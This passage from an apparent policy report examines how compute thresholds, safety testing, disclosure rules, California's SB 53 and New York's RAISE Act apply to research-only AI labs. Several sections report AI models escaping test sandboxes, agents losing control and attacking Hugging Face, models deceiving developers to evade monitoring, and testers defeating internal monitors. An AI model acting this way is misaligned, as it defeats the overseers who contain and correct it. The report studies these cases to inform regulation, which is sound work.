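The EU's definition handles this case better because it depends on what a model can do. But it requires a model to display generality, so an agent partway through training might not qualify. California's word "designed" covers the developer's intention from the start, and Ineffable says it wants a system to discover all knowledge. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model generally meets the EU definition if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, images or video. Neither a superlearner without language nor LeCun's predictor, which outputs lists of numbers, would clearly meet this test. The Commission treats the test as indicative, so it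 could still include them. The Act's exemption for research before a model reaches the market is a separate obstacle to covering them.

AMI's aims make its position harder to judge. LeCun dislikes the term AGI because he considers human intelligence "quite specialized", according to a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. A world model for one factory would probably fall outside both laws, as it should, but one that could control any machine would be general in practice, even if LeCun didn't call it AGI.

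### Training compute as a measure of danger

Even a model that meets the definition falls under SB 53 only if its training used more than 10^26 operations. Sara Hooker, who later co-founded the neolab Adaption Labs, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between computing power and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. The three labs' research on new kinds of AI strengthens her argument.

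Better methods can produce the same abilities with fewer operations. If Recursive's 1.3-fold improvement also worked on large models, three such improvements in a row would reduce the example lab's training run from 2×10^26 to about 9×10^25 operations. The model would be just as capable, but SB 53 would no longer cover it. This is only an illustration, because gains on small models often shrink or disappear at larger scale.

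Recursive could also do important work without any large training run. Contestants in the speed race use eight H100 chips, so a 77.5-second run takes about 2.5×10^17 operations. SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations is about 400 million times higher. At $2 per chip-hour, Recursive's $410 million contract with Amazon would pay for about 3×10^26 operations in total. If the company divided them among thousands of experiments, no single model would come near the threshold.

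With trial-and-error learning, it is also unclear which operations count. For AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind used 5,000 chips to play practice games and only 64 newer ones to train the network on the results. SB 53 counts the computing power used to train a model, including later reinforcement learning, but doesn't mention simulations. If nine-tenths of the example lab's operations went into running simulated worlds, leaving those out would reduce its total from 2×10^26 to 2×10^25, well below the threshold.

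Finally, a system that keeps learning has no obvious end to its training. On 10,000 chips at the usual speed, it would pass 10^26 operations after about 289 days, without a new run or any sudden change in its abilities. By then it might have been dangerous for months, or it might still be harmless.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute thresholds well in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They accept that computing power is an imperfect measure and propose it only as a first filter for identifying models that regulators should examine more closely. A developer can estimate how much computing power a model will need before training starts, and a regulator can check the estimate against chip purchases and cloud bills. Measuring it costs almost nothing, and small companies know at once that they are exempt. Capability tests, by contrast, require a finished model and testers with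 access to it.

The defence applies reasonably well to new kinds of AI. A lab with an efficient method has good reason to use it on as many chips as it can afford, as Safe Superintelligence did when it decided that its research was worth scaling. Reinforcement learning needs especially large amounts of computation because the system has to generate its own experience. NVIDIA, which is designing infrastructure with Ineffable, describes reinforcement learning agents as converting computation into new knowledge. Legislators can also revise a threshold, and SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year from 2027.

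Heim and Koessler are persuasive about the first filter, and large training runs will probably remain a good warning sign for most labs. Recursive is a serious exception because its most worrying activity, automated research, may not require a large run of its own. A filter for automated research would have to look at the company's total computing power or its research activity, as some of the alternative triggers do.

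### Testing systems that are not language models

Most current safety tests rely on language. Testers ask a model for help with a weapon, see whether it refuses, and read the reasoning it writes before it answers. Lermen warns in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that monitoring written reasoning is fragile and may not work on future systems. Such monitoring might be impossible from the start with a superlearner that had never seen human writing, because the system would have no reason to think in English. It also wouldn't understand the testers' questions.

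Training without human data might also make a superlearner safer. A system that has never read about viruses can't repeat what virologists know, and it won't have learned from novels how people deceive one another. But it also won't have learned any human values from them, and it might discover dangerous facts that testers didn't think to look for. Nobody has built such a system, so researchers can't yet say which effect would be larger.

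Experiments with smaller systems show that good performance can hide faults. Researchers trained one agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end, because it had learned to go right rather than to collect coins. Its training scores could not have revealed this, since going right had always led to the coin. KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human, had a different hidden weakness. A team led by Tony Wang and Adam Gleave trained an opponent to look for its faults, and this opponent won more than 97 per cent of games against it. An amateur player then learned the opponent's method and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

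Both methods also apply to a superlearner. Testers could change one feature of a simulated world at a time, or train a second system to search for failures. They could also look inside the network. Researchers have found familiar chess concepts, such as threats to the king, in AlphaZero's internal calculations, although it was not trained on human games. That worked because people already knew which concepts to look for, so a system that developed unfamiliar concepts would be harder to interpret.

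World models are probably easier to test. Engineers can compare their predictions with what happens and inspect a plan before a machine carries it out. Existing safety standards for robots and medical devices would cover some of AMI's intended uses.

Recursive's system writes code and runs experiments, so testers can use many of the methods they already use on coding agents. The main difficulty is the amount of information, because Lermen expects automated research to produce more than people can review. Containing the system is also difficult. A Recursive co-founder said in a talk published by Conffab that the company's agents work in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. This is a sensible precaution, but both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models have reached real systems from tests meant to contain them.

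Any single test would be less useful for a system that learns continuously, because the system would keep changing afterward. The lab would need to repeat the tests or stop the learning at intervals. With no release date to prepare for, it would also have to choose when to run the first test.

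## Magic's safety policy and what other research labs publish

A lab with no release to prepare for can still decide in advance when it will test a model for dangerous abilities. Magic, a start-up that trains models to write software, did this in 2024, when it had no product on general sale. Its AGI Readiness Policy bases the timing on a model's score on a programming test.

Magic's aims are close to Recursive's, though Magic isn't one of the twelve labs in Etzioni's *The Virgin Unicorns* (2026). According to Sequoia Capital, Magic wants to automate AI research and coding. CapitalG, which first invested in Magic in 2023, says in its profile *Magic* that the company is a public benefit corporation.

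### What Magic promised

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies and quotes Magic's main provisions. Magic named four dangers and gave a rough level of AI ability at which each would need strong safeguards. It listed biological weapons, unlike the other three, only as a potential concern.

| Danger | What the model could do at that level |
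|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Cut an expert attacker's costs at least tenfold |
| AI research | Replace senior researchers, or speed up progress dramatically |
| Autonomous replication | Pay for endless copies of itself through cybercrime, if told to |
| Biological weapons | Help a non-expert make a virus or other agent that could cause a pandemic |

Tests for such abilities are expensive to design, so Magic postponed them until a cheap test showed that they were needed:

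1. At the end of a training run, Magic's engineers measure the model's score on LiveCodeBench, a public set of problems from programming contests. They also use private tests.
2. If the model solves more than 50 per cent of the LiveCodeBench problems, Magic must add a full set of danger tests and planned safeguards to its policy. It must do so before "substantial further model development" or a public release.
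3. If adequate danger tests aren't ready by then, Magic halts development until they are.
4. If a model crosses a red line for any of the four dangers, Magic applies safeguards. In the worst case, it pauses development until it has contained the danger.

None of these steps depends on revenue, and only the second mentions a release, which is one of its two possible deadlines. METR counts Magic among the eight companies with conditions for halting development, but not among the nine with conditions for halting deployment. It counts Amazon, Naver and xAI only among the nine. Magic's emphasis on development suits a research-only lab, whose risks come from training a model and using it internally.

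Magic makes these decisions internally. Its engineers run the tests, possibly with outside advisers, and must tell the managers and the board immediately if a model exceeds the threshold. A designated employee also reports the latest scores to the board every quarter. The board can raise the threshold after consulting outside experts on security and AI safety, but the experts cannot veto the change. A founder who controlled the board's votes, as Mira Murati reportedly does at Thinking Machines, could therefore raise it alone.

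The policy has two other weaknesses. A model's score depends partly on the instructions and tools testers give it, so a careless test could make a model look weaker than it is. METR doesn't list Magic among the seven companies that promise to draw out a model's full abilities. Magic also promised its stronger protections against theft only "if and when" its models proved proficient in one of the four dangers, and a thief might already have copied the weights by then.

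### A score that small models now beat

The best AI models passed the 50 per cent threshold long ago. *LiveCodeBench* (2026), by the model-testing company Vals AI, listed a top score of 90.52 per cent, for Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September 2026. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because their scores no longer differ enough to tell them apart. In an earlier set of Vals AI results, from 2025, the best model solved about two-thirds of the problems.

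Even small models score above Magic's threshold. Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B* describes a 14-billion-parameter model that scored 67.87 per cent after four days of extra training on 48 chips. That is about 4,600 chip-hours, which would cost less than $20,000 even at twice the hourly price assumed for the example lab. The model it started from had already scored 60.79 per cent. These scores come from different versions of the benchmark, so they aren't strictly comparable, but all are well above the threshold.

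The example lab's language model would almost certainly pass too. If the lab had adopted Magic's policy, it would have needed a full set of danger tests from the day training ended, or had to stop development. An outdated threshold is therefore stricter than a new one if the company keeps to it, but it no longer gives any warning. Magic assumed that its models would improve gradually and pass 50 per cent before they became dangerous. A well-funded lab can now pass 50 per cent easily with its first large model. Microsoft AI (2026) reported 87.7 per cent for the first model it built with a new training process.

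Magic doesn't seem to have updated the policy by the end of 2025. In December METR listed newer versions of the policies of several companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but none for Magic. It quoted Magic's list of dangers in the same words as its March edition, and Magic was still promising the full set of safeguards for later. Any competitive coding model would have scored well above the 50 per cent threshold by then. Magic may not have trained one, may have raised the threshold, or may have fallen behind on its promise. Outsiders can't tell which, because under the policy the scores go to the board and not to the public.

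Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a red line, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Magic could withdraw its pledge to halt development just as easily, since its own board can change the terms.

### What the labs in Etzioni's table have published

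Most of the policies that METR compared followed a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish a safety framework, to define the level at which they would consider risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. Four more companies had joined by March 2025, according to METR.

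None of the labs in Etzioni's table was among the original sixteen, and most of them didn't exist yet. They also aren't on METR's December 2025 list of published policies. That list isn't exhaustive, since METR noted that IBM and Samsung had published similar documents, and some of the labs were only a few months old when it appeared. But if any of the labs had published a detailed framework by then, METR would probably have noticed.

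Safe Superintelligence has published only a general promise to keep safety ahead of capabilities. Four of the other labs have said or published enough about safety to compare them with Magic.

| Lab | Most specific public statement on safety | Limit on training or internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Magic | Danger tests once a model passes 50% on LiveCodeBench | Halt until the tests are ready |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Staged release with outside testing | None; its planned "stop conditions" cover release only |
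| Recursive Superintelligence | A promise to prioritise safety | No stopping point named |
| AMI Labs | Systems that plan "subject to safety guardrails" | Guardrails not specified |
| Ineffable Intelligence | A research paper by its founder on correcting bad rewards | None; the paper makes no commitments |

Thinking Machines has the best record on publishing test results, having published Inkling's when it released the model. Recursive most needs a policy like Magic's, because its business plan is to automate AI research, which is one of the four dangers in Magic's policy. A programming score would be a poor trigger for AMI or Ineffable, whose systems may never write code. They would need an early sign of danger that suits their own research, such as a system's success in controlling an unfamiliar machine.

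A small lab could start from METR's template for developers whose models are still behind the frontier. Like Magic's policy, the template has two stages. The lab first runs a general test of ability, then runs full tests for dangerous capabilities once a model passes a threshold.

### Why disclosure follows releases

Companies usually publish safety information in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model and reports its abilities, test results and safeguards. At launch, customers want to know what they are buying, journalists are paying attention, and outsiders can soon check the claims by using the model. A research-only lab has no customers asking for a system card and no launch where leaving one out would be embarrassing.

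The organisations that grade AI companies reinforce this habit. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts to grade nine companies for its Summer 2026 index. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

No research-only lab was among the nine companies. The institute mainly chooses companies that have deployed the most capable models, or that once did and are still investing in new ones. A lab that has never let the public use a model can't meet this main condition. The institute also consulted the rankings of 11 April 2026 on Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, and made sure to include at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia.

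The Future of Life Institute made one exception on the basis of research. DeepSeek had fallen out of the top ten, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of its "sustained investment toward superintelligence-level research". Safe Superintelligence would easily qualify on those grounds alone, but DeepSeek, unlike Safe Superintelligence, had released models before.

This method gives research-only labs less reason to improve than labs that are graded. Mistral received an F and public advice to publish a safety framework, but a research-only lab with an equally empty record gets no grade and no bad publicity.

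The institute could grade such labs on part of its index. Of its 37 indicators, 12 cover safety frameworks, plans for existential risks, and governance, including whistleblower protection, and none of these requires a released model. Most of the nine indicators for current harms do, because they measure things like a model's results on public benchmarks and the privacy of its users. The main obstacle would be getting evidence, since the institute relies on public documents and a voluntary survey. It acknowledges that it can't always distinguish poor safety practices from good ones that a company keeps secret.

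### What a lab could report about internal use

A more direct remedy is for companies to report on the models they use internally, whether or not they ever release them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) proposes 15 questions for companies to answer, covering what the models can do, what staff use them for, which safeguards apply, and who makes the rules. The questions concern models that do "privileged" work, such as AI research, safety testing or maintaining the company's core systems.

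Charnock and colleagues would give priority to four disclosures that they consider useful and relatively cheap:

- which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and how it would respond to them
- how the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public models in risky areas
- which safeguards apply to the internal models
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how

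They prefer regular reports to extra pages in a system card, because a card covers only the work behind one released model and could omit other research. A company would report every 90 days, or sooner if its use of the models changed significantly. At its present rate of spending, the example lab would publish about eleven reports before its money ran out, but it might publish none if it waited for a release.

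The second of the four priorities needs a small change for a lab with no public models. The example lab could compare its model with other companies' public ones, which would show outsiders whether it was near the frontier.

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some of the answers secret. Charnock and colleagues warn that details of how a company divides its computing power could reveal its research strategy, and that a precise account of its work processes would help competitors. A description of its monitoring could show an attacker, or the model itself, how to avoid detection. They suggest publishing a summary and giving the details to regulators or trusted evaluators in confidence. For the example lab, the division might look like this:

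| Could publish | Should share only in confidence |
|---|---|
| The kinds of work the model does | Its exact role in training the next model |
| Roughly how long it works without supervision | The share of computing power it uses |
| The worrying behaviours that staff monitor | How the monitors work and how testers fooled them |
| The share of training changes that experts review | The errors and sabotage they found |
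| Forbidden uses, and how staff can report problems | Details of reports and internal audits |
| The approximate number of people with access | Who they are and what they can change |

A short public statement could cover most of the left-hand column. The lab might write that 30 of its 80 staff can use the model, that the model writes code and runs experiments for up to four hours at a time, that an expert reviews every change the model makes to the training code, and that the model has no access to its own weights. This would tell a competitor almost nothing about how to build the model. But the first report would reveal that the lab had a capable model, which could attract thieves as well as competitors, so the lab should secure the weights before it publishes anything.

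The work might also be harder for a small lab than Charnock and colleagues expect. They didn't estimate how much time or staff it would take, but they think reports would take fairly little effort after the first one, since developers can reuse material from their system cards and safety tests. The example lab has no system cards, but it has only one large model to describe. If it can't say what that model does or who checks its work, that is a more serious problem than the effort of writing a report.

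A more troubling objection is that pressure to disclose could discourage a company from examining its own practices closely, because it might have to publish what it found. Confidential reports reduce this risk, although a company might still worry about what regulators would think. Competitors could also respond to news of rapid progress by speeding up their own research. This is a good reason to leave exact figures on computing power out of public reports, but a weak reason to hide safeguards.

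Outsiders would also find it hard to check the reports, because they can test a released model but can't see how a company uses an internal one. Charnock and colleagues think companies have little incentive to mislead, partly because state law requires the largest developers to publish how they manage these risks. That argument is weaker for a research-only lab, which may have no such duty.

Outside evaluators can do some of the checking. David Rein of METR spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses. In May 2026 METR published the first assessment of the risks of internal use at several companies, after Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models. All four companies have products and large revenues, but METR's work didn't depend on their having them.

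## State laws in California and New York: computing power and revenue

METR could assess those four companies' internal models only because the companies gave it access. California and New York require some safety practices by law, and California also requires reports on internal use. In both states, whether a company must comply depends on its revenue and the computing power it used for training. A research-only lab can exceed the computing threshold but not the revenue threshold, so most of the duties don't apply to it.

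### Who counts as a large developer

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first state law specifically on the safety of the most advanced AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

Under California's SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts to train a frontier model, defined as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, even if it never intends to release the model. The example lab therefore became a frontier developer on the first day of its training run. A large frontier developer must also have had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The example lab has raised $3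 billion from investors but has earned no revenue, so it isn't a large frontier developer.

| Duty under SB 53 | The example lab | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Make no false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Protect safety staff who report dangers | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a transparency report on release | Basic facts only | Basic facts and risk assessments |
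| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | No | Yes, normally every quarter |
| Run an anonymous channel for staff concerns | No | Yes |
| Pay civil penalties for violations | No | Up to $1 million each |

Only large developers have duties specific to internal use. Their frameworks must cover how they decide to use a model extensively inside the company, how they protect unreleased weights from theft, and how they handle a model that gets around oversight. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any risk assessments they make of internal use. The example lab has none of these duties, even though it uses its model only internally, while a chatbot company that has trained a frontier model and earns $501 million a year has all of them.

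SB 53 sets no safety standard, so large developers still write their own frameworks. It also gives no official the power to stop a training run or forbid internal use of a model.

### What the example lab must report

The example lab would have 15 days to tell the Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident. If it found an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it would have 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable authority. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

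- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A model contributes to a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that causes more than $1 billion in damage or seriously harms more than 50 people.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

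The rule on deception suits a research-only lab best, because nobody has to be hurt before it applies. But a lab can report only the deception it notices, and SB 53 doesn't require smaller developers to monitor their models. The rule on theft is much weaker. If a foreign government copied the example lab's weights, the lab wouldn't have to report it until somebody was injured. The break-ins by Anthropic's models during cybersecurity tests injured nobody, so a lab probably wouldn't have had to report similar ones either.

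SB 53 also doesn't require a company to announce that it has passed 10^26 operations. California might therefore not know that the example lab was a frontier developer until the lab reported an incident.

The ban on false statements covers anything materially misleading that a frontier developer tells the public about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A lab that says nothing about safety can't break it. If Safe Superintelligence has started a large enough training run, the ban applies to its promise that safety will always stay ahead of capabilities, but a court would struggle to find such a vague promise false.

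### Duties without a penalty

The example lab could also break most of these rules without facing a penalty under SB 53. The penalty section (Counsel Stack, *California § 22757.15*, 2025) covers missing documents, false statements and unreported incidents, but it applies only to a "large frontier developer", which is a company above the revenue threshold. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties.

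Another California law, the Unfair Competition Law, might apply. It prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, with penalties of $2,500 per violation, and SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws in place. The attorney general could argue that hiding an incident was an unlawful business practice. The lab would answer that legislators deliberately spared smaller developers from penalties. No court has yet ruled on this question.

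### Which staff can speak up

Unlike the other rules, the whistleblower rules let employees go to court to enforce them. A frontier developer of any size may not punish a covered employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It also can't use a confidentiality agreement to prevent such a report. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but the rules apply even if the company hasn't broken any law.

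An employee who sues only has to show that their report probably contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. A judge can order a temporary remedy, which stays in force during an appeal, and can make the company pay the employee's legal fees.

The main weakness is the definition of a covered employee as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If three people at the example lab worked on safety and security, the other 77 might have no protection under this section. A lab could reduce the number of protected staff by giving nobody responsibility for safety. Courts must interpret SB 53 liberally, so an engineer who guards the model weights would probably be covered, but a researcher who only saw something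 alarming might not be.

California's general whistleblower law protects other employees, but only if they have reason to believe that they are reporting a violation of the law. That protection is less useful at a lab with so few legal duties. It would cover an engineer who reported that managers had hidden a reportable incident, but not one who reported a lawful training run because she thought it was reckless.

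Some neolabs fall outside even these rules. By the estimate given earlier, Thinking Machines trained Inkling with about a ninth of the computing power that would make it a frontier developer. Unless it has begun a much larger training run, SB 53's protections don't cover its staff.

### Previews for investors

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it "deploys" a new model, which means making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The definition excludes access given mainly for "developing or evaluating" the model, so a lab can let METR test a model without having to publish a report.

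The exclusion probably covers an investor who tries the model for a few days before deciding whether to invest, even though the investor is evaluating the company rather than the model. If the investor's staff then used the model in their daily work for six months, that would be much harder to call an evaluation. The rumoured private testing of Safe Superintelligence's model in August would raise the same question if it took place and the model was large enough.

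The answer would have limited consequences for safety. A smaller developer's transparency report only has to give the developer's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. None of this would show whether the model was dangerous. But the report would reveal that the model existed, which could be important news if the lab were secretive.

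### When a shareholder's revenue counts

A lab's revenue includes that of its affiliates, defined as anyone "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" it. A lab owned by Google, as DeepMind is, would count as large however little it earned itself. Nvidia's revenue is hundreds of times the threshold, but a minority stake in a lab doesn't normally give Nvidia control, so its revenue wouldn't count toward the lab's.

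SB 53 doesn't define control, and an investor with enough vetoes might come close to having it. Founder control makes that less likely. At Thinking Machines, Mira Murati can reportedly outvote the rest of the board, so it would be difficult to argue that any investor controlled the lab. But if a founder also controlled a large business, the lab and the business would be under common control.

It is also unclear whether interest on investors' money counts as revenue under SB 53, which doesn't define "gross revenues". Accountants normally record interest at a technology company as other income, not revenue. At 4 per cent, the example lab would earn $120 million a year on $3 billion in the bank, and Project Prometheus would earn about $650 million if it held all of its $16.2 billion in cash. If interest counted, Prometheus could become a large developer without selling anything, provided it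 also trained a frontier model.

The test also uses revenue from the previous calendar year. If the example lab launched a product in January 2027 and earned $2 billion by December, it would not have to publish a safety framework until 2028.

### How revenue entered the law

SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's predecessor to SB 53, had no revenue threshold. It would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required safety protocols before training began and prohibited companies from using or releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Newsom vetoed it in 2024, saying that safety rules needed to be based more firmly on evidence about AI systems and their capabilities.

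Wiener's second bill was much narrower, but in early July 2025 it still covered every company that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The example lab would have had to publish a safety protocol and its assessments of the risks from internal use. On 16 July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed adding a threshold of $100 million in annual revenue "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". At the time, the bill imposed its safety duties only on "large developers", so this change would have exempted the example lab from all those duties.

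By September, legislators had divided the companies into two groups. They raised the revenue threshold to $500 million but imposed a shorter list of duties on all frontier developers, so the bill again covered the example lab. In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) attributes the narrowing of the bill to opponents' concerns. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, opposed the bill, while Anthropic supported it.

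Several other changes in those weeks affected labs without products:

- Companies would send summaries of internal-use assessments to the state in confidence instead of publishing the assessments.
- Theft of weights would count as an incident only if it led to death or injury.
- Contractors lost their whistleblower protection.
- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- The attorney general lost the power to revise which developers the law covers.

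Legislators could have kept the summaries confidential and still required them from every frontier developer.

### The case for sparing start-ups

Legislators had reasonable grounds to be cautious about regulating small companies. A large company can leave a safety framework to its existing legal and security departments, while a start-up may have to take researchers away from their main jobs. High fixed costs would also favour incumbents.

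Revenue is a fairly good measure of some risks, because a company that earns $500 million from AI probably has many customers who could misuse its models. Revenue is also a familiar figure that accountants can check.

The argument is weaker for companies that have already passed 10^26 operations, because a poor start-up can't afford a training run that costs about $140 million. If the full duties required five people at $500,000 a year each, they would cost $2.5 million a year, or about 0.2 per cent of the example lab's research budget. Those five people would be 6 per cent of its staff, which is a noticeable burden on a small team but would hardly put it out of business.

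This could change as computing gets cheaper. If prices halved every two years, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $35 million after four years, and many more companies could afford it. Most of them would be well behind the frontier by then. Legislators would need either a higher compute threshold or a measure of company size to avoid covering them all.

The Department of Technology could address this in its yearly recommendations. The first set, due by 1 January 2027, must include any changes needed to ensure that the term "large frontier developer" still applies to "well-resourced" companies. A lab with $3 billion is well resourced by any ordinary standard, so the department could reasonably propose a test that covers it, though only the legislature can adopt the change. Cities can't act in the meantime because SB 53 overrides local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic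 risk.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The bill took a different approach, measuring a company's size by its spending on computing. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of over $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The bill defined a large developer as a company that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing to train such models.

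The example lab would have met both conditions with its single run, which cost about $280 million. The run would have cost less than $100 million only if an hour on a chip had cost less than about 72 cents, rather than the assumed $2. According to a commentary on Mondaq, a legal publishing site, either a spending test or a revenue test covers the country's largest AI developers. This is true of companies with popular products, but a well-funded lab with nothing on sale meets the spending test and not the revenue test.

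Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. She objected that it would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced the spending test with California's $500 million revenue threshold.

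| Text | Test for the full duties | Would they bind the example lab? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | 10^26 operations and $100M training cost | Yes |
| SB 53, early July 2025 | 10^26 operations | Yes |
| SB 53, proposal of 16 July 2025 | 10^26 operations and $100M revenue | No |
| SB 53, as enacted | 10^26 operations and $500M revenue | No |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | 10^26 operations and $100M computing cost | Yes |
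| RAISE Act, March 2026 | 10^26 operations and $500M revenue | No |

The final New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that it covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, so a model can be covered even if it has no customers. Developers must report safety incidents, which could include a model deceiving its developers, within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

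New York also introduces a form of registration. Davis Polk explains that developers will have to file disclosures with the state. This duty appears to apply only to large frontier developers. If so, officials still wouldn't receive a list of research-only labs. Requiring every frontier developer to register would take little effort, and officials would at least know whom to ask.

New York's Department of Financial Services will enforce the RAISE Act and has broad authority to make rules under it. California gave no agency comparable power. The department could clarify uncertain terms without waiting for the legislature, but it couldn't ignore the revenue threshold. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

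### The first attempts at enforcement

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under SB 53, alleging that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied (Nolan, 2026). Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, told Fortune (2026) that the alleged violation was especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. A company can choose its own safety plan and mainly has to follow it and be honest about it. A lab that doesn't have to adopt a plan can't commit this kind of violation.

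On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, took a different legal route and sued OpenAI over its models' attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a doctrine that lets the state act against threats to rights the public shares. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards while training and experimenting with models. The attack involved about 700 AI agents and lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

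An OpenAI spokesperson said California's lawsuit appears to single out one company for a problem every major lab has found, and that OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the allegations.

The case matters to research-only labs because the models were experimental. A public nuisance claim doesn't depend on a release or on revenue, so Bonta could use the same argument against the example lab if its model attacked another company. The deception claims would be harder to use because they rest on OpenAI's public assurances about safety, and the example lab might have made none.

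The investigation also shows that a state can learn about incidents a company has not made public. Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena in September. By his account, the company acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. An attorney general needs a reason to open such an investigation, which in this case was an attack on an outside company. A research-only lab whose models caused trouble only on its own servers might never attract an attorney general's attention.

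The financial penalties may be small. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by OpenAI Group and one by the OpenAI Foundation, the two defendants, the penalties at $2,500 per violation would total $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted each misleading statement or affected user. The suit also seeks an order to change how OpenAI tests its models, which would probably do more for safety.

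### Federal attempts to override both laws

Republicans in Congress have tried several times to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. In November 2025, they were seeking support for another attempt (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). On 11 December, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state laws they consider obstacles to a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the agencies would need to win in court or persuade states to give way. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed the order.

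Two later proposals would combine federal duties with limits on the states. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, published a draft House bill. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. It would also bar states for three years from adopting or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

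*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a stronger version that senators were negotiating in September. This version would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws. Neither proposal had become law by early December.

A single national standard would spare companies from following two sets of rules that differ on points such as the deadline for reporting incidents. SB 53 already allows for this in part, since the Office of Emergency Services can accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict. Bonta, whose office is building its own AI expertise, has warned against giving Congress exclusive authority because it has often failed to agree on data protection and AI, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses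 on xAI investigation* (2026).

The House draft's ban on state laws about development would be especially important for a research-only lab. The example lab's duties under SB 53 began when it started training, so a court could easily find that they target development. If the federal duties then applied only to companies with large revenue, the lab would lose its few state obligations and gain no federal ones. Bonta's suit against OpenAI could probably continue because it relies on general laws that don't mention AI.

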